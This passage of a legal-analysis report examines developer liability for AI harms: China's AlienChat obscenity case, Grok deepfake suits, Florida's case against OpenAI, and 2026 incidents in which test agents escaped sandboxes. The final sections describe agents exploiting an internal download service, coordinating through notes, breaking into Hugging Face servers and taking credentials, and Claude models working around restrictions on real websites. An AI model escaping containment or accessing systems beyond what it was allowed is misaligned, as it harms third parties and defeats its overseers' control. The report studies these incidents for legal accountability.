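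Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about the offence from the beginning, although the appeal court's adjustment to it seems minor. According to 刘, police opened the case as illegal use of an information network and detained Wang on suspicion of producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for both producing and disseminating the material, but later charged Wang only with disseminating it. The first court rejected that charge and convicted Wang of producing it, and the appeal court then combined the two. Producing and disseminating are alternative ways of committing the same crime in China, so adding one does not require a longer sentence. Chinese appeal courts also generally cannot increase a sentence when only the defendant has appealed.

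### Whether writing a system prompt is producing the content

A person can disseminate obscene material that somebody else made, but to convict Wang and Li of producing it, the first court had to decide that they had made text that no human wrote, in conversations that users led. The court reasoned that they had used technical means to make the model produce obscene content and had played the decisive part. It also cited China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which hold service providers responsible as content producers for their services' output. This resembles the American argument that Section 230 does not protect chatbots because their makers help create the text. But a rule that makes a company answerable to regulators for content does not necessarily determine who committed a crime.

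The defence said that Wang and Li had changed the prompt to make the characters livelier and more emotional. It also argued that users had steered the conversations towards sex and that each chat was private, so the harm to society was limited. The first court accepted that the chats had not spread in the usual way, but considered the harm serious because there were so many chats. That finding is hard to reconcile with the appeal court's decision to add "disseminating", unless sending obscene text separately to thousands of paying users counts as dissemination.

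Zhou Xiaoyang, Wang's lawyer, also questioned whether the prompt had caused the obscene replies. 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026) reports that he asked the court to allow an experiment. An experimenter could send the same user messages to the same model with and without the disputed phrases, repeating each message many times because a model's answers vary. If 30% of the replies were obscene with the phrases and 28% without them, the prompt would have made little difference, and the users or the underlying model would be a better explanation. If the share fell from 30% to 2% without them, the prompt would be the main cause. The test would work only with the version of the model that AlienChat used in 2023 and 2024, which might no longer be available.

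Even a good result for the defence would leave the evidence of what Wang and Li intended. A prompt that permits explicit sexual content shows what its author was willing to produce, whether or not the prompt was needed. It does not prove that the author wanted every user to have sexual conversations, since the author may have had several reasons for wanting a less inhibited chatbot. After the first judgment, Chinese legal experts called for clearer safety rules for AI services, according to Cao (2026).

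A court in Yuyao, in the neighbouring province of Zhejiang, has convicted developers on stronger facts. 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large games company, set out in 2024 to copy a foreign pornographic chatbot for profit. He and five others bypassed a model's restrictions, wrote characters for sexual conversations, and let paying users turn the scenes into pictures. Their service produced about 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Investigators examined all the animations and 12,500 of the stills, and found that most of each kind were obscene. The group had earned only $24,000, but its members received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

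Zheng's group argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The judges answered that users could act only within a framework the group had built, and that the group had substantial control over the output. One judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that an ordinary model comes with filters and is not a criminal tool, but that the defendants had turned it into one. Zhu also said that sentencing should take into account how easily AI produces large quantities, and that judges should not simply count images as they would for pornography made by hand.

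In the Backpage case, American prosecutors could use edits to advertisements as evidence of the staff's intent. A system prompt could likewise be evidence of a developer's intent, even if no employee saw the messages the model generated. Prosecutors would have a harder time finding an underlying crime, because sexual text written for adults is usually legal in the United States. The Yuyao judgment offers little guidance on a general-purpose chatbot whose developer tried but failed to block sexual content.

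### How the United States and Britain responded to Grok

Some of what Grok allegedly generated is criminal under US law, especially realistic sexual images of real children, but no US prosecutor is publicly known to have charged xAI or X over the images. The response has been civil. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 and ordered xAI two days later to stop creating and distributing such images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to remove intimate images did not yet apply.

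In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, and its subsidiary X Corp. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), the states allege that Grok's designers ignored the industry's safety standards and deliberately set weak limits to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. Virginia says the companies saw sexualised images of real people, including children, as a market opportunity. The complaints cite safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and said the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. xAI also allegedly sent the national centre for missing and exploited children tens of thousands of reports, 90% of which were too incomplete for the centre to act on.

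If those instructions exist, they are the same kind of evidence used to convict Wang and Li, though much less explicit. AlienChat's prompt invited sexual content, while an instruction to presume good faith could be a clumsy attempt to avoid refusing harmless requests. That ambiguity may not matter much in the attorneys general's civil suits, but it would matter a great deal to a prosecutor who had to prove that somebody knew Grok would produce sexual images of children.

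Private plaintiffs have also gone to court. *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* (Jonniaux, 2026) describes a complaint in which a victim of child sexual abuse accuses xAI of training its AI on images of that abuse. Most complaints about Grok concern its safeguards, which xAI can change, but this one concerns the model itself, and a court that upheld the complaint might order xAI to destroy it.

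xAI has meanwhile blamed its users. In July 2026 it sued one whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to create illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The suit supports the company's position that misuse of Grok is the user's fault. The court in Yuyao rejected a similar argument, but its defendants had removed the safeguards themselves.

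Britain relied mainly on regulators, although it has moved to make supplying some AI image tools a crime. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of users seeing illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In February the data protection regulator opened an investigation into how X and xAI had used people's personal data.

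Ofcom said it could not investigate images people created in the separate Grok app, because the Act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances, such as when users can share the results with each other on the same service. Its case therefore concerned what X allowed to spread, not everything xAI's model had made. However, a company that ignores Ofcom's demands for information commits a crime, and in some cases so does the senior manager the company named as responsible for answering them.

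## Florida investigates and sues OpenAI, April to December 2026

Florida's attorney general can both sue and prosecute a company, and James Uthmeier is pursuing both options against OpenAI. He announced an investigation of the company on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). On 21 April he added a criminal investigation over the Florida State University shooting, and on 1 June he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

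### The chat logs and the subpoenas

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, of killing two people and wounding six on 17 April 2025. Schneider (2026) reports in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* that they intend to seek the death penalty. In April, Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reported that the evidence against him included more than 200 AI messages and that his trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026.

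Uthmeier says the messages show Ikner asking which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed in the state's civil case, gives more detail, some of it from a suit by a victim's widow. Ikner allegedly asked how many deaths would bring a school shooting national attention. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at his university. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to operate the kind of handgun he used.

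The Office of Statewide Prosecution, which is part of Uthmeier's department, sent OpenAI subpoenas. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists what they demanded:

- Policies and internal training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others
- Policies on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes, with the dates of any changes
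- Charts of senior managers and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT, for two dates in 2024 and the day of the shooting
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting

Prosecutors could use the charts and staff lists to decide whose knowledge to investigate. Safety test results and messages in which staff discussed violent users would be better evidence of what those people knew, but the published demands do not mention them. Uthmeier said he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He also admitted that he was in "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

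OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime. It told reporters that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. It also said it had contacted the police about the suspect's account after the shooting and was still cooperating.

### Would a person have been guilty of murder?

Uthmeier's main claim is that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He bases it on section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes. Under that section, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that somebody then commits or attempts is a principal in the first degree, and a court can punish the helper as severely as the person who carried out the crime or attempt.

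His press release does not mention that the helper must intend the crime. Florida's standard jury instructions require "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", as well as words or actions that were meant to help and did help.

Suppose a clerk in a Tallahassee gun shop had answered Ikner's questions. Explaining how a handgun works is part of the clerk's job, and anyone might say when a student union is busy. But a clerk who also heard the questions about deaths and news coverage would probably have guessed what Ikner was planning. If he kept helping, a jury could infer that he wanted the attack to happen, though he could reply that he took the questions for morbid curiosity. So Uthmeier may be right about a person who heard and understood everything, but that person would not automatically be charged.

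OpenAI's public answer does not fully address this theory either. Under Florida's rule, advice or practical help is enough, even without encouragement, and it is no defence that the criminal could have found the same information in a library. OpenAI's stronger argument is that nobody at the company meant to help Ikner.

### Whose intent could count as OpenAI's

Florida's statutes define "person" to include corporations, so a prosecutor can charge OpenAI but not ChatGPT. To prove the company's intent, the prosecutor would have to prove the intent of someone who works there. No employee is publicly known to have read Ikner's chats before the shooting. In this respect the case is weaker than the one over Tumbler Ridge, where families allege that a safety team read the killer's conversations months before the attack.

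Prosecutors could look instead at the people who designed ChatGPT and decided to release it. Some of them probably knew that a few users would ask for help with violence, but knowing of that general risk falls well short of wanting one of those users to succeed. Showing that managers had deliberately avoided finding out would not be enough either. Courts can treat such willful blindness as knowledge, but the rule on principals requires intent.

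Just Security suggests that prosecutors would need proof that a company had done something to make criminal use easier, such as setting up a model to bypass its own safety filters or teaching users to evade them. Backpage's staff gave customers this kind of help, but FedEx did not, and nothing Uthmeier has published suggests that OpenAI did.

Matthew Tokson, the University of Utah law professor, told AFP something similar. The Star notes that earlier convictions of companies such as Purdue Pharma and Volkswagen rested on choices by executives, salespeople or engineers. In the Florida case, Tokson said, "it was a product that encouraged this crime".

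### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

A prosecutor who could not prove intent might charge manslaughter instead. In Florida, a person who causes a death through culpable negligence commits manslaughter, a felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The standard jury instructions describe culpable negligence as "gross and flagrant". The defendant must have consciously followed a course of conduct that he knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury.

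The words "should have known" help the prosecution, but it is unclear what "likely" means for a product with a billion users. Suppose one user in 100 million kills somebody each year with a chatbot's help. The risk from any one user is negligible, yet the company should expect ten killings a year. Carmakers also know that people will die in the cars they sell, and nobody considers that alone manslaughter. So a prosecutor would need to identify a particular flaw and show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, how to fix it.

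According to Just Security, a developer could be at risk if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to specific, imminent and serious harm, and chose not to add feasible safeguards. The civil complaint contains some evidence of warnings. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company said the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. It also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o from months to one week. Like the Raines' lawsuit, it alleges that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

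The quotation from the technical report shows that OpenAI knew of the general problem, but a company that publishes a risk is not hiding it. The allegation about testing is more serious, but the complaint names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", and Ikner is not one of them. Prosecutors would have to find out which model he used and show that better testing would probably have changed its answers. Tokson said a case without internal documents was possible in theory, but "in practice, I think that'd be difficult".

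Prosecutors would also have to prove that OpenAI's negligence caused the deaths. That is harder than meeting the rule on principals, which applies even if the killer could have managed without the help. Ikner allegedly used his stepmother's former service weapon, so he did not get the gun through ChatGPT. If he would have attacked the same place at about the same time without ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI did not cause the deaths in the sense that manslaughter requires.

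Even if the answers made a difference, Ikner's decision to shoot might break the chain of causation. In *Velazquez v. State* (1990), a Florida appeals court dismissed a vehicular homicide charge against a man whose opponent in an illegal street race had died. After the race, the opponent had turned around and driven through a guardrail at high speed. The court thought it unjust to blame the survivor for the dead man's own recklessness. The victims in Tallahassee took no such risk, so a court could distinguish their case.

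A Michigan case is more useful to prosecutors. In 2024, two juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his school with a pistol they had bought him. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed them his drawing of a gun and a bleeding figure, but they left him in class. The parents were convicted even though their son committed the killings. However, they had been warned about him specifically, while OpenAI is not known to have been warned about Ikner.

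The charge for the injuries would be less serious, because injuring someone through culpable negligence is a misdemeanour in Florida, with a maximum of one year in jail. Prosecutors have two years to bring that charge, so their deadline for this shooting is April 2027, while murder and manslaughter have no deadline.

A manslaughter charge might also have to come from a different prosecutor. The Office of Statewide Prosecution can prosecute only certain crimes. These include murder, and the office can take such a case anywhere in the state if the crime is connected to the internet. Manslaughter does not seem to be on the list, so the decision could fall to the state attorney in Tallahassee, whose office is prosecuting Ikner.

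### The Justice Department's statement on neutral tools

Federal prosecutors have signalled that they do not want to charge developers merely for making a tool that others misuse. In an August 2025 speech, Matthew Galeotti of the Justice Department said that writing code without ill intent is no crime, and that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent, should not be held responsible" for other people's misuse of them. A chatbot that answers questions from hundreds of millions of people is arguably such a tool.

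The statement gives OpenAI little protection in Florida. State prosecutors do not have to follow federal policy, and even federal defendants cannot enforce a speech in court. Galeotti was also talking about people who intentionally help criminals, whereas culpable negligence requires no intent to help anyone. Two weeks before the speech, a federal jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors can therefore charge a toolmaker with a crime that does not require sharing the users' aims.

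### Section 230 can block a state prosecution but not a federal one

Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, does not affect federal criminal law. But it bars liability under inconsistent state laws, and courts have applied this to state crimes as well as civil claims.

Backpage benefited from this difference before federal prosecutors charged its executives. In 2016 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, charged the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, with pimping and two of the site's owners with conspiracy. A judge in Sacramento dismissed the charges that December because they rested on advertisements written by other people. Section 230 did not bar the federal case that followed in 2018. Congress amended Section 230 the same year to allow some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, but it made no exception for homicide.

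If Uthmeier charged OpenAI, he would therefore have to show that ChatGPT's answers were the company's own content. No appeals court is known to have decided whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's content. OpenAI's point that the facts came from public sources could help it, but a chatbot does more than pass on what others wrote when it selects facts and arranges them to suit one user's plan.

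### The civil suit of 1 June

The civil suit covers far more than the shooting. Uthmeier filed it in Highlands County, in central Florida, against Altman and five OpenAI companies. Lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, are also representing the state. The complaint has ten counts:

- Four under Florida's consumer-protection law, for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and for collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent
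- Negligence and gross negligence
- Defective design and failure to warn
- Fraudulent misrepresentation, against the companies but not Altman
- Public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or safety of the community

Florida repeatedly alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killers, but none of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting. The consumer-protection counts are probably the strongest, because they concern what OpenAI advertised and how it treated children. The state says OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" while it had no way to verify users' ages. The state can prove that such a claim was misleading without showing that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

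The injury claims are more doubtful because the right to sue over a death normally belongs to the victim's family, and OpenAI can argue that the state is trying to take over claims that others are already pursuing. For the fraud count, Florida law requires the speaker to have known that the statement was false, but Florida's complaint alleges only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers.

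Florida's consumer law defines "willful" much more broadly than copyright or export law does. A company violates it willfully if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Each willful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The state is also seeking damages and a permanent court order. Uthmeier said OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

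OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. Companies can often do this when the plaintiff comes from another state, but a state government does not count as a citizen of any state. OpenAI therefore had to argue that the case raised a question of federal law, because the complaint relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Florida replied on 10 July that it was using COPPA only to show that the company had broken Florida law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026).

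Cannon agreed with the state and sent the case back to state court, where Florida had filed it. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that she had found no federal jurisdiction over the claims. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any law. The dispute over which court should hear the case took up much of the summer.

### The request to stop new models

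On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the suit continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. It also wants the court to end features that keep users talking and the chatbot's use of first-person language.

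The state normally has to show that it will probably win the suit, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida courts have relaxed some of these conditions when a statute lets the state ask for an injunction. In its motion, the state cites a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents as evidence of urgency, though most were unrelated to Ikner or to children.

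The limits on minors fit the suit well, because the complaint is largely about how OpenAI markets ChatGPT to families. Stopping model development is a much bigger step, although the complaint lists inadequate safety testing among the unfair practices to be stopped. A judge in a rural Florida county would be deciding how a California company builds products for the whole world, and OpenAI can argue that a ban on misleading Floridians doesn't require that much control over its products. The court would also have to decide what counts as a sufficient guardrail, with no Florida statute to guide it.

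The motion argues that OpenAI's leaders have called for restraint and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. But a company can sincerely want a rule that slows every developer and still oppose an order that stops only its own work.

### How the criminal and civil cases compare

| | Principal to murder | Manslaughter | Consumer-protection claims |
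|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | Somebody at OpenAI meant to help with the killings | Gross carelessness caused the deaths | OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly |
| State of mind | Intent that the crime happen | Knew or should have known that death or great injury was likely | None for an order; knew or should have known for penalties |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Preponderance of the evidence |
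| How the case begins | Indictment by a grand jury | A prosecutor can file the charge | A complaint, which the state has filed |
| Maximum financial penalty for a company | No fine | $10,000 per death, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher | $10,000 per willful violation, besides other relief |

The penalties for murder are designed for human defendants. Florida punishes first-degree murder with death or life imprisonment, and its general law on fines excludes capital crimes. If a jury convicted OpenAI of murder as a principal, it is unclear what the judge could do to the company apart from ordering it to compensate the victims. For manslaughter, the basic maximum fine for two deaths would be $20,000. The court could set a higher fine based on the families' financial losses, but a fine based on OpenAI's earnings from one student's account would presumably be trivial.

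By contrast, the civil complaint alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in Florida. If the court found one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. A civil judge can also order OpenAI to change its product, which would do more for future users than a fine.

A criminal case could still send managers to prison, and Uthmeier has said that individuals should be held accountable if they knew of the danger and put profit first. Tokson thought even a light sentence would have a "big reputational impact" on the company, but he considered civil suits more promising. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, stressed the higher burden of proof in criminal cases and said regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecution.

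The civil suit may also help the criminal investigation. Through discovery, Uthmeier's civil lawyers can ask for the test results and internal messages that the subpoena's published demands did not include. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let the government use a company's answers from a civil case to convict its executives. It suggested the result might differ if officials had brought the civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution. Florida's ten counts make it hard to show that the state sued solely for that reason.

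As of early December 2026, no ruling on the injunction has been made public. The criminal investigation was continuing on 1 June, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Since then, no charges against OpenAI or its staff have been made public, nor has any decision to close the case. In September, Uthmeier began campaigning for a new state law that would heavily fine companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. That may mean he doubts that existing law is enough to convict OpenAI.

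## AI agents break into other companies' systems, July to December 2026

Florida's September request to stop OpenAI's new models relied partly on break-ins by the company's AI agents. The most serious came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then found that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A person who did the same on purpose would probably be guilty of a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But nobody at either company is known to have chosen these targets, which makes a prosecution much harder.

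### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test gave agents 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used weaker safeguards than its customers get, to see what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents could still download software packages through a service that OpenAI ran internally, and they used flaws they found in that service to get out of the sandbox.

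OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks left notes for one another on the download service, reached the internet on 8 July and searched for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. California alleges that about 700 agents joined the attack. The attack did not improve their scores, because most of them already had answers that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted.

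Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and announced the connection on 21 July.

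OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack, which matter to any argument that it was reckless:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to this same test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the download service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

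The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the notes or understand their significance. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another group of agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

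OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

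In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude attacked the real one. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of those systems was at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

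In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its first explanation. It had originally said that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. It now concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had shown "recklessness". The word describes the models' behavior and does not mean that anyone at Anthropic was reckless in the legal sense.

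In October, Anthropic also disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Some of these actions would not be hacking even if a person had done them, because anyone may fill in a public form. However, knowingly giving the police false information can be a different crime.

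### What the anti-hacking law requires

The CFAA is section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, and these are the parts that a prosecutor or a victim would be most likely to use:

| Part of § 1030 | What the defendant did | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information | Intended the access |
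| (a)(4) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained something of value by fraud | Acted knowingly and intended to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sent code or commands that damaged a computer | Sent them knowingly and intended the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and damaged it | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss | Intended the access |
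| (g), a civil claim | Caused someone damage or loss by breaking one of the rules above | Whatever that rule requires |

Most of the other elements look easy to prove in the Hugging Face case. The agents had no permission to access the systems, and they obtained information. The law defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems. According to Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace its credentials and hire outside specialists. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude deleted a real company's records.

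Lawyers who see a criminal case against OpenAI point to the clause on reckless damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might show reckless disregard of a known risk if it tells a very capable model to exploit software flaws, disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside. This fairly describes what OpenAI did. But in the statute, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intended the access.

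Suppose an engineer logs in to a competitor's server to read its price list and crashes the server by running a clumsy search. The engineer intended the access and may have been reckless about the crash, so the clause applies. Now suppose another engineer is testing an attack program on the company's own network and forgets to disconnect it from the internet. The program finds the competitor's server and crashes it. This engineer may have been even more careless than the first, but never meant to access the competitor's server.

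### Whose intent counts when no person chose the target

One way around this problem is to treat the agents' behaviour as evidence of intent. Above the Law notes that the agents were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, and cites the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts should judge intent by how a system functions and not by whether it has a mind. Written reasoning published by OpenAI could support such an argument, because in it one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". Prosecutors would have strong evidence of intent if an employee had written that in an email before carrying on.

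The rule that makes a company answer for its employees' crimes has always depended on a human being's state of mind. Even if a court extended the rule to software, the prosecutor would have to show that the agents acted at least partly for OpenAI's benefit. The agents were doing a task OpenAI had given them, but OpenAI wanted to measure their abilities accurately, and the stolen answers made the measurement worthless.

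Prosecutors would therefore probably look for a person who knew what was happening. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew that agents were misusing OpenAI's own network, but the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if someone had seen the agents inside Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and left them running, because a jury could reasonably treat that as a decision to continue the access. OpenAI says it noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July. That delay helps the defence in a hacking prosecution, though it could also help a plaintiff prove negligence in a civil suit.

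Anthropic's position is slightly different, because its tests did instruct Claude to break into a computer. But the people running the tests meant a simulated one. If they honestly believed that Claude could not reach any other computer, they did not intend to access anyone's real system.

No court has decided how to assess intent when an autonomous AI system breaks in, according to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In the closest recent decision, on 5 August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling is of little help in assessing agents that picked their own target.

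### What the Morris worm case decided

Robert Morris's worm also entered computers that he had not individually chosen. Morris, then at Cornell, released it in November 1988 to show how weak computer network security was. He meant it to spread widely without disrupting anything, and programmed it to check whether a computer already held a copy. But he badly underestimated how often it would copy itself, and computers at universities and military sites around the country slowed down or crashed. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

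Morris argued on appeal that he had never intended to cause harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that this did not matter, because the law as it then stood required only that he had intended the unauthorised access. Cohen and colleagues rely on the case because the worm did its damage without further direction from Morris. Under the ruling, a developer cannot escape liability just because its program selected the victims or because the harm was greater than anyone expected.

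On the question of access, though, the case against Morris was much stronger than one against OpenAI would be. He wrote the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, and misjudged only what it would do there. OpenAI put its agents in sandboxes to keep them away from other people's computers. *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case that Cohen and colleagues also cite, differs from OpenAI's situation in the same way. A judge let a car owner sue under the CFAA over a remote software update that unintentionally caused damage, but Porsche had meant to send the update to the car. A developer would be in Morris's position if it released a hacking agent onto the internet with instructions to enter any server it could.

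### Whether the test was reckless

Recklessness would still matter to the clause on damage, to punitive damages and to public opinion. Above the Law compares OpenAI's test to a crash test in which engineers take the brakes off a car to see what happens. Developers routinely remove safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability, and OpenAI neither told the models to attack Hugging Face nor wanted them to leave the sandbox. Above the Law concludes that the test lacks the hallmarks of criminal recklessness. The article appeared soon after OpenAI's first announcement, before the public knew about the warnings of May and June. A developer that has already seen a model leave its sandbox has less excuse for running the test again.

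OpenAI can point out that it rebuilt the download service and blocked the known routes before running the test again. The agents then escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about. A jury would have to decide whether two days of repairs were a reasonable response or whether OpenAI should have kept the test closed until it understood why its agents kept getting out.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That standard is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone there was that certain. Calo also thinks it will be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated such an attack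 now that one has happened. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) makes a similar prediction about the next company in this position. Both are probably right, and easier proof of foreseeability would help a plaintiff who sues for negligence, but a CFAA prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, explains that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access. Another offence in the Act covers reckless damage, but only by a person who knows they are acting without authorisation. The firm asks whether it should be a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. A proposed offence of failing to prevent AI crimes would partly close the gap.

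### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Section 1030(g) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a victim of hacking sue for money or a court order. The victim usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Hugging Face could probably show several times that amount. It would only have to prove that its claims are more likely true than not, but it would still have to prove that somebody intended the access. The section also bars claims for negligent software design, so OpenAI could argue that the CFAA does not cover a complaint about badly built sandboxes.

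An ordinary negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the losses. The warnings of May and June would be its best evidence. Courts are sometimes reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, but Hugging Face could reply that the agents interfered with its property.

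Hugging Face is not publicly known to have brought either claim. In OpenAI (2026), the company's first announcement of the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was "grateful for the collaboration". OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models to help it defend its systems. The two companies also do business with each other, and a private payment would be much quicker than a lawsuit, though no such payment has been reported. Hugging Face has until July 2028 to bring a CFAA claim, so it can wait to see what emerges from other cases.

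### Lawsuits and inquiries by others

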